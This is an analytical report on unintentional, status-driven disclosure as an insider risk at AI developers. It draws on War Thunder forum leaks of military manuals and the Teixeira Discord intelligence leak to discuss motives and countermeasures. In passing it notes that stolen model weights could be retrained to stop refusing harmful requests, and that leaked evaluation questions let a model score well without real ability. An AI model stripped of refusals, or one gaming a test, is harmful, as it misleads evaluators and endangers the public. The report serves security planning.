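# Casual and status-driven disclosure as an insider risk for AI developers

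## What disclosure without malice is, and what AI developers have to lose

Casual disclosure happens when someone with authorised access to an organisation's secrets reveals them, deliberately or by accident, without meaning to do harm. It is one part of insider risk, the chance that people an organisation trusts will harm it, intentionally or not. It particularly matters to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), because some of their most valuable knowledge is short enough to share in conversation.

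Suppose an engineer from such a company is at a party. A stranger says the company's unreleased next model is just a bigger version of the old one. The engineer has spent a year working on it and feels she has to correct the stranger. She says the size has hardly changed and the gain comes from a new way of ordering the training data. The stranger looks impressed, and the conversation moves on.

The engineer in this scene chose to speak, out of irritation and perhaps a little vanity, and gave away something her employer wanted to keep secret. Nobody stole anything or disclosed it by accident. Even careful definitions of insider threat handle her case badly, because they treat whether she meant to disclose and whether she meant harm as one question.

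### Meaning to tell and meaning harm

An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's information, systems or premises, including contractors and partners. CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the standard definition of an insider who means no harm, and the Software Engineering Institute's *Unintentional Insider Threats* (2014) explains its wording. The 2013 version describes an unintentional insider threat as a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who has, or once had, authorised access to the organisation's network, system or data. Without malicious intent, this person does something, or fails to do something, that causes harm, or substantially raises the chance of serious harm later, to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organisation's information. A footnote adds that people can knowingly break a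 rule without malicious intent, such as a guard who does not check badges and so lets in someone who sets the building on fire.

After a second round of research, on insiders whom outsiders had tricked, CERT added the word "unwittingly" to the fourth part of its definition to stress that these people mostly do not understand the effect of what they do. This makes it harder to tell whether the definition covers the engineer. It does if "unwittingly" refers to the consequences, since she foresaw none from a remark over drinks, but not if it refers to the act, because she knew she was telling a stranger about an unreleased model.

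The group's later definition, read literally, excludes the engineer. In the seventh edition of CERT's guide to managing insider risk, Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) define insider threat as the potential for people to use their access, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could hurt the organisation. She acted deliberately but without malice. A security team with only those two categories must count her with the spies or with the people who sent an email to the wrong address, and either choice distorts any later count of what insiders do.

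Asking the two questions separately gives four cases.

| | No wish to harm | Wish to harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Meant to disclose** | Status-driven, argument-driven and well-meant disclosure; whistleblowing | Theft for a rival, espionage, leaks to settle a grudge |
| **Did not mean to disclose** | Careless disclosure | A malicious insider's own accident |

Careless disclosure means exposing information by mistake, through a wrong setting, a wrong recipient or a conversation that someone overhears. Most disclosures by people who were deceived also belong here. In one of CERT's cases, a doctor gave login details to hackers posing as the company's IT department, thinking they were going to a colleague. Few cases fall in the opposite corner of the table, where someone intends harm but not disclosure. An example would be an employee who copies files to take to a competitor and leaves them on an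 open server, where strangers find them.

The engineer belongs in the top left cell. Her disclosure was argument-driven because she revealed protected material to correct someone. If she had volunteered the same fact to seem important or well connected, it would have been status-driven. In practice the two overlap, since winning an argument about an unreleased model also shows who has seen it. Other disclosures are well meant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Some Unauthorized Disclosures of Classified Info Are Routine* describes US officials who regularly discuss classified matters with uncleared people in order to explain, defend or carry out a policy. When Congress passed a measure against such disclosures in 2000, government spokespeople quietly opposed it. After the president vetoed it, one of them, a Mr Bacon, said that some everyday questions cannot be answered without referring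 to classified information. These people believed they were doing their jobs, and anyone at a company who has to answer customers, recruits or journalists feels a similar pull.

Whistleblowing, which means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, falls in the same category as showing off, and asking about harm does not distinguish them. They differ in what is disclosed and to whom. An engineer is a whistleblower if she tells a regulator that her company has hidden a dangerous test result, but not if she tells a stranger at a party who can do nothing about it. Writers disagree on how broadly to define the term. An article published by the University of Manitoba limits it to good-faith disclosure of serious wrongdoing through authorised procedures, the route that earns legal protection against retaliation. Others include a civil servant who goes to the press when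 every internal route has failed.

### Hess's types of leak

Stephen Hess, a scholar of government at the Brookings Institution, sorted leaks to reporters into six types by motive in his 1984 book, *The Government-Press Connection*. Hess (2017) went through the list again on *5 on 45*, a Brookings podcast, and Adweek's *Why Do Leakers Leak?* reprints a fuller version in his own words. The ego leak satisfies the leaker's sense of self-importance, which Hess expresses as "I am important because I can give you information that is important." The goodwill leak earns credit with a reporter for later use. Officials use the policy leak to argue for or against a proposal, the animus leak to settle a grudge, and the trial-balloon leak to see how people react to an idea still under discussion. The whistle-blower leak usually comes from career staff who feel they cannot correct a wrong from inside.

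Hess, who studied Washington leaks for decades, believes that ego is the most frequent cause of leaking, though perhaps not of the major leaks. He thinks this motive is especially common among junior staff, who have fewer other ways to feel important. He offers no count to support this view, and he reports that other observers disagree. He adds that reporters and officials who prefer to see leaks as manipulative and mysterious are flattering their own egos.

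Hess's ego leak is close to status-driven disclosure, and his animus leak matches the wish to harm, although the target may be a colleague rather than the organisation. But all six of his types are deliberate, so none covers carelessness. None covers argument-driven disclosure either. The policy leak comes nearest, but the policy leaker wants to change a decision, whereas the engineer only wanted to be right. In 2017 Hess found that the flood of leaks from US intelligence agencies did not quite fit any of his categories. He also warns that one leak can serve several purposes, so assigning a single motive to an incident often means guessing which of several was strongest.

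The guess still matters in practice. A safer default on a shared folder prevents careless exposure but does nothing to stop disclosure at the party. Vetting for debts, grievances or foreign contacts would not flag the engineer.

### What can escape, and by what route

How much damage a talkative insider can do depends on what there is to tell. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, names four properties that shape how an algorithmic insight can leak. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. The properties are its size and complexity, the number of people who need access to it, the medium it exists in, and whether outsiders can infer it by watching the finished system. Size, location and number of holders are just as useful for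 classifying a developer's other secrets.

| Asset | Size | Where it sits | Who holds it | What talk can carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very large files | Servers | Staff with permission to read the files | Only a way in, such as a password |
| Evaluations | Documents and datasets | Shared folders, partners' systems | Staff and outside testers | Single questions, scores, the gist of a result |
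| Algorithmic insights | From one sentence to a large codebase | Code, documents, chat, people's heads | Often whole research and engineering teams | Often the whole idea |
| Dangerous capability findings | Often one sentence, plus supporting detail | Reports, test logs, people's heads | The finders, and whoever must judge or fix the problem | Often the essential fact |

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them can run the model. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, a RAND researcher, cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. He said that running a stolen copy costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that such models process. A thief can also use the model without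 the developer's monitoring and train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

But weights are too large to leak by talking. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, and reading them aloud at one per second would take about 32,000 years. Developers can also limit where the weights are kept. RAND's earlier scheme for protecting weights requires that they stay on servers and off laptops from the second of its five security levels upward. Casual talk threatens weights indirectly, by giving an attacker a password or the name of a colleague who has access.

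An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and the term covers the questions, the answer keys and the results. These are ordinary documents and datasets, much smaller than weights and harder to keep in one building because testing often involves outsiders. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that government AI safety institutes test the company's models. Each partner adds people, computers and folder settings that the developer does not control. Test questions that circulate can also end up in training data, and a model may then score well only because it has seen the answers.

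Insights vary more than any other asset. Some are training pipelines with tens of thousands of lines of code, too long for anyone to recite. Others are tuning tricks or prompt formats that take a few sentences to explain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It is a compact idea of enormous value, and such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a casual conversation at a party. That judgement comes from a workshop of 20 experts in AI and security and describes what could happen, not documented cases.

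An insight's worth also depends on who hears it. Stolen weights give a thief one model to use immediately, while an insight can improve every model its new owner trains afterwards, but only if that owner has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival who learns the right technique may avoid much expensive work. But some techniques are obvious from a model's behaviour, and competitors rediscover others within weeks. The engineer's remark about training data might lose her company a year's lead or do no harm, and neither she nor the stranger is likely to know which.

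A dangerous capability finding is either a result showing that a model can help cause serious harm or a harmful discovery made with a model. Amodei described one threshold for such a capability, a model whose instructions let an unskilled person do what today takes someone with a doctorate in virology. An insider can reveal in one sentence that a particular model has crossed it. This gives no instructions for causing harm, but a malicious listener learns which model is worth trying to steal or trick. A skilled attacker may need only the name of the program and the faulty function to exploit an unpatched software flaw. People outside the AI developer also learn of flaws early, because the finder has to tell whoever maintains the software. Nevo warned that an attacker who breaks into these reporting channels gets a steady supply of new flaws.

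Insights and dangerous findings are therefore the assets most exposed to talk. The important part is often small enough to remember, and blocking file transfers doesn't stop someone from mentioning it in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that researchers, whose culture rewards open discussion, can lose track of which details are protected and which are publishable, and that former employees may carry proprietary knowledge without realising it. This makes them vulnerable to elicitation, the practice of drawing secrets out of someone through ordinary-seeming conversation. A stranger who wanted to learn how a new model works could make a wrong claim about it in front of an engineer and wait to be corrected. The engineer's motive for correcting the claim would be the same whether or not the stranger was a spy.

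Organisations have three old tools for protecting secrets of this kind. Need-to-know means that people receive only the information their work requires. A compartment is a named body of information open only to people on a list, so members can check whom they may talk to and people outside it have nothing to let slip. An embargo is an agreement to keep a finding private until a set date, usually until a fix is ready. It suits software flaws, where secrecy loses most of its purpose once users have installed the fix. None of these tools stops someone who has the information from talking, but they limit how many people have it, how much each of them knows and, with an embargo, how long a disclosure would matter.

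Case reports and official inquiries can show in detail how one disclosure happened, but not how common such disclosures are. Collections of cases and incidents at AI developers give numbers, but only for what someone noticed and made public. Experiments test motives, but on people with little at stake. Simple models show what follows from assumed figures, and experts offer judgement where nobody has measured. Trials of countermeasures measure whether they change what people do.

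## Case reports: military documents posted to win arguments on a game forum

War Thunder is a free online game in which players fight each other in simulated tanks, aircraft and warships. Its publisher, Gaijin Entertainment, tries to make each vehicle behave like the real one. Players, some of them current or former members of armed forces, argue about inaccuracies on the official forum, and some have posted military documents to try to settle these arguments. *'War Thunder' Forum, Famous for Leaking Government Secrets, Is Shutting Down* (Gault, 2026) reports that this happened almost 20 times in five years.

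These postings are a rare public record of argument-driven disclosure and show how it starts. Gaijin unintentionally practises a form of elicitation by publishing many detailed claims about weapons, some of them wrong, to an audience that includes people who operate those weapons.

### Why a document wins

Claims of experience carry little weight on an anonymous forum, because anyone can say they commanded a tank and other players cannot check. A page from the manual is much harder to dismiss. Gaijin, the game's developer, also uses documents when it adjusts a vehicle, so players who want a change look for them.

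Many of the documents players find are lawful to share. In the forum thread *Information I found on the leclerc*, a player bases an argument about the French tank partly on a book published in 1992. In *A quite possible fix to the SEP V3 hull*, a player arguing about the American Abrams tank links to a test report on the Pentagon's public website and complains that Gaijin has gambled in the past when it lacked information. For equipment still in service, players tend to run out of public sources before they settle the argument. A crew member reading the thread then has better evidence than the other participants, but has a duty not to share it.

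At least once, a player got the game changed temporarily by supplying a restricted document. According to Overt Defense's *UK MoD Reviewing Apparent Uploading Of Classified Challenger 2 Documents* (2021), Gaijin had made the turret of the game's Challenger 2, a British tank, turn faster based on a document a player supplied. It reversed the change after learning that the document was restricted.

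### Four postings

The best-documented case also concerns the Challenger 2. On 15 July 2021 a player argued that Gaijin's model had too little armour around the gun and some parts there in the wrong place. As proof the player posted excerpts from the Army Equipment Support Publication, which is roughly the tank's user manual. UK Defence Journal's *Classified Challenger tank specs leaked online for videogame* reported that the player claimed to be a Challenger 2 commander who had also worked as a gunnery instructor and in an army trials unit. Someone had blanked out parts of the pages, crossed out the marking "UK RESTRICTED" and added a stamp reading "UNCLASSIFIED".

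Another player promptly asked Gaijin to correct the armour. A community manager refused to handle the pages without proof that they were declassified. A senior moderator then reported that the defence ministry's procurement body had never considered declassifying them and did not recognise the stamp. The moderator told the poster that circulating them broke the Official Secrets Act and could bring up to 14 years in prison. By 17 July the moderators had removed the pages and locked the thread. The poster received a warning, and the ministry told Overt Defense that it would review the incident. Gfinity Esports' *Why Do War Thunder Players Keep Leaking Classified Documents?* later described a harsher penalty, the loss of the soldier's access to the forum.

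Nobody has publicly explained the stamp. If the poster added it, they knew the pages were protected and wanted them to look free to share. If someone else added it, the poster may have thought the army had cleared the pages. UK Defence Journal raised both possibilities but could not tell which was true.

Early that October, players were arguing about how fast the turret turns on the Leclerc, France's main tank. One of them, who claimed to have been a Leclerc crew member, posted part of its manual. UK Defence Journal's *Classified tank specs leaked on War Thunder game forums again* called the manual classified. The German gaming site Mein-MMO reported in *Someone allegedly published secret military documents to win a dispute* that it could not confirm this because moderators had already deleted the posts. The moderators acted quickly, although some of the information was still up when UK Defence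 Journal published its report. They told users that such posts endanger the people who work with the vehicles, and they threatened sanctions. UK Defence Journal mentions no specific penalty for this poster.

According to Mein-MMO, the poster complained that the Leclerc's turret was too fast in the game. A French tank crewman was therefore asking Gaijin to make a French tank worse. The poster seems to have wanted to be right more than to gain an advantage in play, though anyone who regularly fought against Leclercs would have wanted the same change.

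The third case, in 2022, concerned ammunition for a Chinese tank. A player posted a photograph of a round lying on a sheet of its specifications, and moderators removed it because they said the material was classified in China. Gaijin banned the player, according to Input's *Meta of honor*, but by then the image was circulating elsewhere and could be found with a quick web search. It is unclear how the player got the photograph or whether they had any connection with the Chinese military. If they merely found it online, they were not an insider, and the original disclosure happened earlier and elsewhere.

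Such posts were still appearing in June 2025, when a player arguing about how the Harrier, a US Marine Corps jet, performs in hard turns attached a page from its flight manual. The manual is unclassified, but a US marking called Distribution Statement C limits it to government personnel and contractors. According to UK Defence Journal, export-control law makes this marking legally binding even for manuals already circulating online. Moderators immediately removed the page, locked the thread and temporarily banned the player. PC Gamer's *War Thunder players have done it again* quotes the player's claim that the manuals "have been opened to be shared". The player seems to have believed this, although the marking was on the front cover. Neither outlet reported that the player claimed to have a military job.

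### How many postings there have been

Published totals differ by far more than new incidents can explain. In September 2023 a flight manual for the F-117, an American stealth aircraft, appeared on the forum. PC Gamer's *They just won't stop* reported Gaijin's guess that this was "probably" the 12th incident, while a volunteer-run online list stood at 10. Shortly before, Hassall, in *Classified military documents leak on War Thunder's official forums… again*, had given that list's total as 11, so it had apparently shrunk while the incidents continued. Almost two years later, UK Defence Journal called the Harrier case "at least the ninth". Sandboxx's *How serious are 'War Thunder's' classified document leaks?* gives a range of 11 to 30, depending on how one counts.

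Much of the disagreement is about the documents' legal status. Some were classified, while many others were unclassified but subject to export controls, which make it illegal to pass them to foreigners without permission. Task & Purpose, a US military news site, reported that in December 2023 a player posted unclassified, export-controlled pages from a manual for the American Bradley fighting vehicle. A count of only classified documents leaves out those pages and the Harrier page.

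Other documents were already available elsewhere before players posted them on the forum. Dot Esports reported that, according to Gaijin's president, Anton Yudintsev, the papers posted in December 2023 had first appeared on other forums. In July 2024 players shared documents on two American fighter jets that had come from the messaging service Telegram, according to Cyber Daily's *War Thunder does it again*. Gfinity Esports noted that the manuals for the MiG-29, a Soviet-designed fighter, had been public since German reunification but still seemed to be classified in Russia.

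Anyone counting the leaks must also decide what counts as one incident and when to start. That same week in July 2024, a player posted training manuals for three Russian tanks in one discussion, which could be one incident or three. Sandboxx starts its count in July 2021, so it misses the restricted document behind the faster Challenger 2 turret, which outsiders know about only because a community manager mentioned it in the later argument. TechRadar's *War Thunder players have leaked restricted military documents... again* dates the first postings to 2019.

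Players appear to have posted government-restricted material on roughly 20 occasions between mid-2021 and the end of 2026. Fewer than half of the postings seem to have involved classified documents, and several involved documents already in circulation. Fewer still came from insiders, but nobody has established how many. Gaijin says it has spoken with hundreds of thousands of players through the forum, but nobody can calculate a disclosure rate because the number of them with access to secret material is unknown.

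The leaks may have slowed. Hassall counted six incidents in the first eight months of 2023, and the same article gives a total of 11. Subtracting that total from Gault's "almost 20" leaves perhaps eight or nine more in the more than three years from then to December 2026. This is weak evidence that players have become more careful, because the two counts may not follow the same rules and reporters may have tired of the story.

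### Why bans and deletions have not ended it

Gaijin posts its rule against restricted material at the top of the forum's most popular section. Moderators delete posts that break it, lock the threads and usually ban the posters. The company insists that it never uses such documents to adjust a vehicle. TechRadar's *War Thunder fans can't stop leaking classified military documents* reprints a plea in which the company told players that these scandals do not help its work. The Challenger 2 argument ended with a community manager announcing that nothing in the game would change without a valid source.

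This removes only part of what a poster stands to gain. The people who contradicted the poster can read the page before a moderator deletes it, so a poster who wanted to be proved right in front of them has already succeeded. Any penalty comes later and falls on someone with nothing left to reveal on that subject, and the next document usually comes from a different player in a different argument. Gaijin can close an account, but only a government or an employer can impose a harsher penalty.

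Some posters also don't think the rule applies to them. Task & Purpose has reported that users are confused about how a declassified document can still be restricted, and the Harrier player's remark suggests the same confusion. Telling these people not to post secrets doesn't work, because they don't believe they have any. AI developers should expect the same problem, since an engineer who has seen a rumour about a model online may conclude that the information is already public and confirm the rumour.

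The community treats the leaks as a running joke. PC Gamer described one common reaction to the Harrier page as amusement that "we did it again". Gaijin joined in with an in-game sticker of its snail mascot refusing a book labelled "Sekrit Dokuments". The sticker may remind players of the rule, or it may make breaking it look like a way to become briefly famous. TechRadar reported that some posters were just showing off something they had learned about a favourite vehicle, which is closer to status-driven disclosure than to trying to win an argument.

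PC Gamer goes too far in doubting that the pinned rule makes any difference, because reporters hear about players who ignored it but not about those who read it and decided not to post a manual. There is also no similar forum without moderators for comparison.

Deleting a post does not remove the copies and screenshots that readers have already saved. Dot Esports reported that Gaijin swiftly deleted the Bradley pages, but they still circulated elsewhere. Yudintsev told Task & Purpose that Gaijin had helped to limit the spread but could "do nothing with what's happening on other platforms". Cyber Daily reported that the Russian tank manuals stayed in circulation after moderators removed them. In the case that Hassall described, the post pointed to a 730-page Eurofighter Typhoon manual on Google's document service, so deleting the post did not by itself delete the file.

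AI developers are in a weaker position than Gaijin. Arguments about how their models work take place on sites they do not run, where they cannot lock a thread or ban anyone. An engineer also may not need to upload a document to win the argument. If other users know where the engineer works, one sentence can be convincing enough, and readers will remember it after the post is removed.

Gaijin is closing the forum. It will become read-only on 28 December 2026, and after 8 February Gaijin will delete everything on it, according to a notice on the game's website, War Thunder (2026). The notice attributes the closure to changes in how people talk online and does not mention leaks. Gault says that leaks are not the reason. Discussion will move to Discord, the chat service on which a US airman leaked classified intelligence in 2023.

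### What press reports cannot establish

Nearly everything in these reports about the people involved comes from the posters themselves. Game World Observer described the Leclerc poster as a former soldier, while UK Defence Journal called him a French Army crewman, and both relied on how he had introduced himself. The posters' motives are just as uncertain. UK Defence Journal presented the Challenger 2 poster as someone who wanted the tank to be accurate, but Input repeated a claim from an online discussion that the same player had earlier misstated the tank's figures, apparently to get it improved in the game. The player may have had both motives, and a reporter who has only the posts cannot tell which mattered more.

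Reporters also see only some disclosures. These postings made the news because they were public, included documents and were funny. If someone had sent the same page privately to one other player, it would probably have left no trace outside the two accounts, and a moderator might not notice a crew member who typed the right figure from memory.

The most important group missing from these cases is the tank crews and aircraft engineers who read a wrong claim on the forum, knew the right answer and didn't post it. There must have been some, but there is no count of them. The cases show that the urge to correct someone can be strong enough to make a person break a signed secrecy declaration, but without that count an AI developer cannot use them to estimate whether to expect this from one engineer in ten or one in ten thousand.

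## An official inquiry: the Discord leak of US intelligence

In April 2023 FBI agents arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, for posting secret US intelligence in a chat group on Discord. Prosecutors obtained Discord's records of what he wrote, and Air Force investigators questioned the people he worked with, so his case is much better documented than the War Thunder postings, for which outsiders have little to study except the posts themselves.

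### How a chat group came to hold Top Secret documents

Teixeira enlisted in September 2019 and served with the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod, where he maintained classified computers that other people used. The job required a Top Secret clearance with access to "sensitive compartmented information", which is intelligence given extra protection because of how the government obtained it. He received both in 2021. He could then log in to JWICS, a computer network that carries Top Secret intelligence, and anyone who could log in to repair it could also read what was on it.

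Teixeira ran a Discord chat room, or "server", called Thug Shaker Central, where members discussed current and historical wars. The Washington Times (2023) put the membership at about 20 to 30. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Lueckenhoff (2023) reported one member's account of the leak. The member said that Teixeira at first typed out classified material as paragraphs of text, but began to worry that someone would catch him copying it at work, so he took documents home and photographed them. According to the member, the photographs started to appear around January 2023.

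This member dated the first posts to December 2022, but Teixeira acknowledged in his own messages that he had posted classified information before then. The Justice Department's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* puts the start around January 2022, and the Air Force's investigators, citing the FBI, put it in February. He posted secrets for about a year before the public heard of it.

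In February 2023 the same member reposted one of the documents, on the war in Ukraine, elsewhere on the internet. Teixeira had opened it about a day earlier, according to government logs. Air Force Times reported that the material had appeared on other Discord servers by late February and on Twitter in March. The first press reports appeared around 6 April, and that day Teixeira used his government computer to search classified reporting for the word "leak". He told another user to delete all messages and tell others to do the same. The FBI arrested him on 13 April, and agents found a smashed tablet, laptop and games console in a dumpster at his home.

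### What he wanted from it

The best evidence of Teixeira's motive is what he wrote to the group before he faced prison. The Justice Department's *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023) describes messages in which he named the intelligence agencies his information came from and invited other users to request what they wanted to see. In March 2023 he told them he was stopping, and wrote that he had been "very happy and willing and enthusiastic" to share something that very few people get to see. MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* quotes another message: "This information I give here is less than half of what's available." He added that he was not supposed to be telling them any of it. Prosecutors chose these extracts to argue for keeping him in custody, so they may not be typical of his messages. But they show him telling his friends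 that few people had access to what he knew and that he had much more of it.

Jodi Cohen, who led the FBI's Boston office, said Teixeira had told agents that he wanted to boost his ego, impress his anonymous friends and "set the record straight" about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to The Washington Times (2024). His lawyers said he wanted to educate his friends about world events and never meant to harm the United States. NTD's *Prosecutors Seek 17-Year Sentence for Air Guardsman Over Ukraine War Leaks* quotes their description of him as autistic and isolated, with online friendships deeper than any he had made in high school.

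These accounts served opposite purposes at sentencing, but they are compatible. A person can want both to tell friends what is really happening in a war and to be admired for knowing it. Teixeira leaked mainly for status, though he also had some of the wish to correct others that drove the War Thunder players. Whatever he thought of the war, his disclosures were not whistleblowing, because he made them to a private group of gamers who could not act on any wrongdoing the documents might have shown.

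Prosecutors did not have to prove that Teixeira wished anyone harm. The section of the Espionage Act they used covers anyone who wilfully passes on defence information with reason to believe it could be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024 to six counts of wilfully retaining and transmitting such information. Prosecutors asked for about 17 years and the defence for no more than 11, and in November 2024 Judge Indira Talwani sentenced him to 15. The Air Force also charged him with obstructing justice and failing to obey a lawful order. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in US prison*, his lawyer told the federal court that he had agreed to resolve those charges, with a court-martial due in March 2025. GBH's *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison*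 (2024) noted that he could face a dishonourable discharge.

Teixeira's leaks lasted a year, while War Thunder's moderators usually removed a manual quickly. This was partly because Teixeira administered the server himself, so nobody else in the group had the authority to delete his posts or ban him, and outsiders could not see the posts. His audience also stayed the same from week to week. A player who wins an argument on a public forum has little reason to post again on that subject, but someone known among friends for having inside information has to keep supplying it. Teixeira called his posts "updates" and described what he did as covering an event, much as a reporter would.

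A small private group can also make disclosure feel safer than it is. Teixeira could not control whom the group's members told, and a single member's repost started the spread. AI researchers also belong to small group chats with friends from university or former jobs, and an AI developer can see no more of those chats than the Air Force could see of Thug Shaker Central.

### Four incidents at work

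The Secretary of the Air Force ordered an inquiry into Teixeira's unit, separate from the criminal case. The Air Force Inspector General's *Report of Investigation (S9691)* (2023), completed in August and released on 11 December, is the fullest public account of what his colleagues knew. They had noticed him four times with intelligence he had no reason to read.

| Date | What colleagues noticed | What supervisors did | What security officials heard |
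|---|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | He was viewing Top Secret intelligence pages | Nothing in writing | Nothing |
| 15 September 2022 | He was viewing intelligence again and copying something onto a Post-it note | Told him to shred the note, take no more notes and stop research he had no need for; wrote a memo | Nothing |
| 25 October 2022 | At a briefing he asked very detailed questions and tried to answer others with what seemed to be Top Secret information | Ordered him to stop his "deep dives"; wrote a memo | Nothing |
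| 30 January 2023 | He was viewing intelligence again | Wrote a memo and told more senior squadron leaders | A much milder version, without the memos |

Nobody checked what was on the Post-it note or whether he shredded it. At the October briefing, leaders asked him how highly classified his information was. He said it was classified but also available from open sources, and investigators did not believe him. The Harrier player on the War Thunder forum gave much the same excuse.

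The October incident is the most revealing of the four because Teixeira did at work what he was doing online. He shared information with an audience that was interested in the war and didn't have it, even though people in the room could punish him. A spy would have stayed quiet in that briefing, so people who disclose secrets for status may be easier to notice than spies, although many people show off at work and never tell an outsider anything.

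Each response might have been reasonable to an isolated incident. A junior airman was too curious, and his supervisor gave him an order and put it on file. By January, however, he had ignored two direct orders, which was a much stronger warning than any of the four incidents alone. The security officials who might have recognised the pattern never received the memos.

### Why his supervisors kept it to themselves

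The Inspector General concluded that three people in Teixeira's supervisory chain understood their duty to report what they knew and intentionally failed to do so. They feared that security officials might "overreact". The fear had some basis, since the Inspector General found that a full report would probably have led officials to restrict Teixeira's access to the systems and the building. He needed both for most of his work as a technician repairing classified computers.

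Teixeira's supervisors had seen him read and take notes, but the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit following unauthorized disclosure* reports no evidence that they knew he was posting anything online. They were probably weighing the certain and serious harm that acting would do to a young colleague against a danger that seemed remote. A manager at an AI developer who notices an engineer reading about other teams' projects would face a similar choice, and most such engineers are presumably just curious.

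Other people in the unit stayed silent because they were confused about the reporting rules. Military instructions were inconsistent about whether to report a security problem to a supervisor or to a security official, and some airmen wrongly thought that telling a supervisor was enough. Formal punishment was also slow. Many members of the wing were serving on federal orders, so a local commander had to coordinate any discipline with a squadron at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland. Some supervisors may have avoided this process by giving verbal warnings or writing informal memos, which left some airmen with several memos but no proper oversight.

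The deepest confusion was about need-to-know. Some staff believed that anyone with the right clearance and a login could read whatever they found on JWICS. The mistake is understandable, because a 1995 executive order treats need-to-know as a judgement made by the person who holds the information and is about to share it. That works for a paper file in a safe, where someone has to ask the custodian for it. On a network nobody hands anything over, so unless the system itself imposes limits, readers judge for themselves whether they need a document. Newer rules for the most sensitive intelligence allow people to acquire only what their duties require, but the Inspector General found that only a limited number of security standards reflected this change.

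The unit's leaders made this worse by encouraging computer technicians, including Teixeira, to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The leaders called this "know your why". The Inspector General judged it improper because the briefings contained more highly classified information than the technicians needed. The invitations also made it harder to challenge Teixeira for reading intelligence. Companies have the same good reason to explain to support staff what they are supporting, and an AI developer that presents unreleased results to the whole company is doing something similar.

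### What would have stopped him

The Inspector General said that if any of the three supervisors had come forward, the disclosures might have been less extensive and ended several months sooner. The dates support this, but Teixeira had already been posting for about half a year when a colleague first noticed him in the summer of 2022, so even a perfect report then could only have stopped the later disclosures. A full report on 30 January 2023 would have come late but could still have mattered, because it was in February that Teixeira opened the Ukraine document Lueckenhoff used to justify the arrest.

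Limits on browsing could have worked earlier and without requiring anyone to report a colleague. Teixeira needed access to the system to maintain it, but not to the intelligence stored there. The Inspector General listed the lack of such limits among the indirect causes and did not claim that they would have prevented the leak. They are still probably the strongest available measure, because they would have blocked his access to the intelligence he typed out and photographed. But they are hard to apply fully to technicians, who may have the privileges needed to bypass them.

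The government already had records that could have exposed him. One agency had logs of certain documents he opened, and another could monitor searches on its classified networks. Investigators used both to build the case against him in April 2023. The Justice Department cites records showing that from about February 2022 he opened hundreds of classified documents unrelated to his job. Nobody seems to have acted on these records during the year he was posting. The Air Force had an office for combining such data with reports from colleagues, but it relied on airmen raising concerns with the wing's security staff, who then had to pass them through a higher command.

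Checks on printing would have addressed a narrower problem, which was that anyone on Teixeira's crew could have printed large numbers of documents unnoticed. He worked nights on a three-person crew that mainly watched the heating and air-conditioning and answered the phones. When no intelligence missions were running, the crew had the facility to themselves, and its members sometimes spent hours alone in different parts of it. Nothing controlled or monitored print jobs.

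Printing controls would not have stopped him from typing out what he had read, as he did for most of the year, but they might have kept the leak small. The typed paragraphs circulated for about a year without causing public alarm, and the leak became public within about three months of the first photographs. One likely reason is that strangers, like the players on the War Thunder forum, believe a photographed page more readily than an anonymous claim. This is an inference from the order of events in one case, and it may not apply to AI developers, because a typed sentence about a training method can be useful to a rival who can test it, even without a document to prove it.

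Teixeira's background check had also turned up negative information, but the service that decides on clearances approved him anyway. The published summary of the inquiry does not identify it. According to court filings, he was suspended from high school in 2018 after a classmate heard him talk about Molotov cocktails, guns and racial threats, and the local police refused him a firearms permit that year because of it. The Inspector General thought the negative information could have justified closer monitoring and that the unit might have acted faster if it had known about it. Remarks about weapons are a poor guide to whether someone will tell secrets to friends, so if this incident was the negative information, knowing about it would mainly have made supervisors less willing to give him the benefit of the doubt.

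### How much weight the inquiry can bear

The Inspector General's staff could require airmen to answer questions and could compare their answers with memos written at the time, so the sequence of incidents is about as reliable as any evidence on this subject. The finding that three people intentionally stayed silent is a judgement about their state of mind, made on the preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it was more likely than not. The claim about "several months" is an estimate of what security officials would have done. The inquiry offers no independent findings on motive, because it left that question to the FBI and the Justice Department.

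The inquiry's list of contributing causes calls for more caution. Inspectors explaining a disaster will find lapses, many of which may also exist in units where nothing went wrong. The Air Force Inspection Agency gathered views from 199 members of the wing, and 80% thought the security training was ineffective. Members described people following colleagues through secured doors without using their own badges, and leaving classified terminals unlocked. Yet Teixeira is the only member of the wing the inquiry connected with the leak. Lapses this common explain why he could continue for so long, but they cannot by themselves explain why he shared secrets and the others did not.

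The same problem affects the four incidents, which look alarming because readers know that a leak followed. Nobody has counted how many other technicians read intelligence they did not need, received a mild rebuke and never disclosed anything. If there were hundreds, a supervisor who treated Teixeira as merely nosy was making an assumption that is usually correct. Ignoring a rebuke twice is better evidence of risk than the browsing, since fewer people would carry on after a direct order.

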